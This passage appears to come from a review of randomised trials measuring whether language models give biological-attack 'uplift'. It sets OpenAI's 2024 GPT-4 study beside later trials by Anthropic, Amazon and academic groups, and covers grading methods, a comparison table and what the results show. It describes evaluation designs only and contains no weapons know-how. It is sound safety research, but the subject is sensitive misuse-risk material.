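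Amazon's scoring addressed two weaknesses in OpenAI's. Graders marked each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so an early mistake did not lower the marks for later stages. They could also give brief notes a high completeness score if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the details, which reduces the advantage of having a model write them out. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether the writer had used the model, and another expert joined if their scores differed too much.

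The paper is less reliable about the 2024 study. Its main text includes OpenAI's work among evaluations that relied on qualitative judgements "without control groups, randomization, or predefined statistical thresholds". A table in its appendix correctly lists the same study as a randomised trial of 100 people, analysed with statistical tests and a Bonferroni correction. Anyone who reads only the main text will think OpenAI's design was much weaker than it was. The main text also says that RAND tested GPT-4, while the table lists RAND's models as anonymous.

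### What later researchers kept and changed

| Trial | Model | Participants | Task | Outcome | Analysis plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | Two unnamed models from 2023 | 12 teams of three, plus three extra teams | Attack plan, up to seven weeks | Viability, 1 to 9 | One main score, t-tests | 0.22 points lower with a model (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | GPT-4, research-only for experts | 50 experts, 50 students | Five written tasks, up to five hours | Accuracy, 1 to 10, and four other measures | No primary outcome named, Bonferroni correction | 0.88 points higher for experts, 0.25 for students, not significant after correction |
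| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3, with and without safeguards | 30 experts, according to Amazon | Harmful biology questions | Accuracy and time | Warning level of a 25% gain | Minor uplift without safeguards, none with them |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 without safeguards | 8 to 10 per group | Acquisition plan, up to two days | Percentage score | Risk levels of 2.8 and 5 times, no significance test reported | 2.53 times the control score |
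| Romero-Severson and colleagues, December 2025 | ChatGPT o1 | 10 novices | Laboratory task, about three days | Completion | Descriptive | 3 of 5 with the model and 1 of 5 without, on the first attempt |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Several models from 2025 | 57 novices | Eight test sets, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Accuracy | Combined estimate with an interval | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
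| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Several models from mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Completion of three core tasks | Preregistered primary outcome | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without; combined estimate 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | Unnamed, unreleased Amazon model | 139 in biology | Attack plan, six hours, with four more for some to revise it | Expert ratings | Criteria fixed beforehand, Bonferroni correction | No material uplift in biology |

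Every later trial also used the internet as its comparison. As OpenAI had, Anthropic tested a model without safeguards, and Amazon used graders who didn't know who had used the model. Researchers mostly replaced OpenAI's five short tasks with longer plans, standard test questions or laboratory work. Hong and colleagues used a single primary outcome instead of OpenAI's long list of equal measures, while Amazon used many measures but decided beforehand what would count.

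The later trials also mostly recruited novices, the people most likely to gain a new ability from a model. As a result, few trials other than Anthropic's Claude 3 trial and OpenAI's repeat with GPT-4o have directly followed up OpenAI's most suggestive finding, the experts' gain of 0.88 points.

None of the later trials tested the same version of GPT-4, so none confirms or overturns the 2024 result. Anthropic's Claude 3 trial had the most similar result. The large gains in 2025 show that the small uplift from GPT-4 didn't predict how much later models would help, but they don't show that OpenAI underestimated GPT-4. The results from Active Site and Amazon don't show that GPT-4 gave no help, either. OpenAI could separate the effect of a better model from the effect of a different task by giving its original five tasks to new participants and randomly assigning them to the internet alone, research-only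 GPT-4 or a current model.
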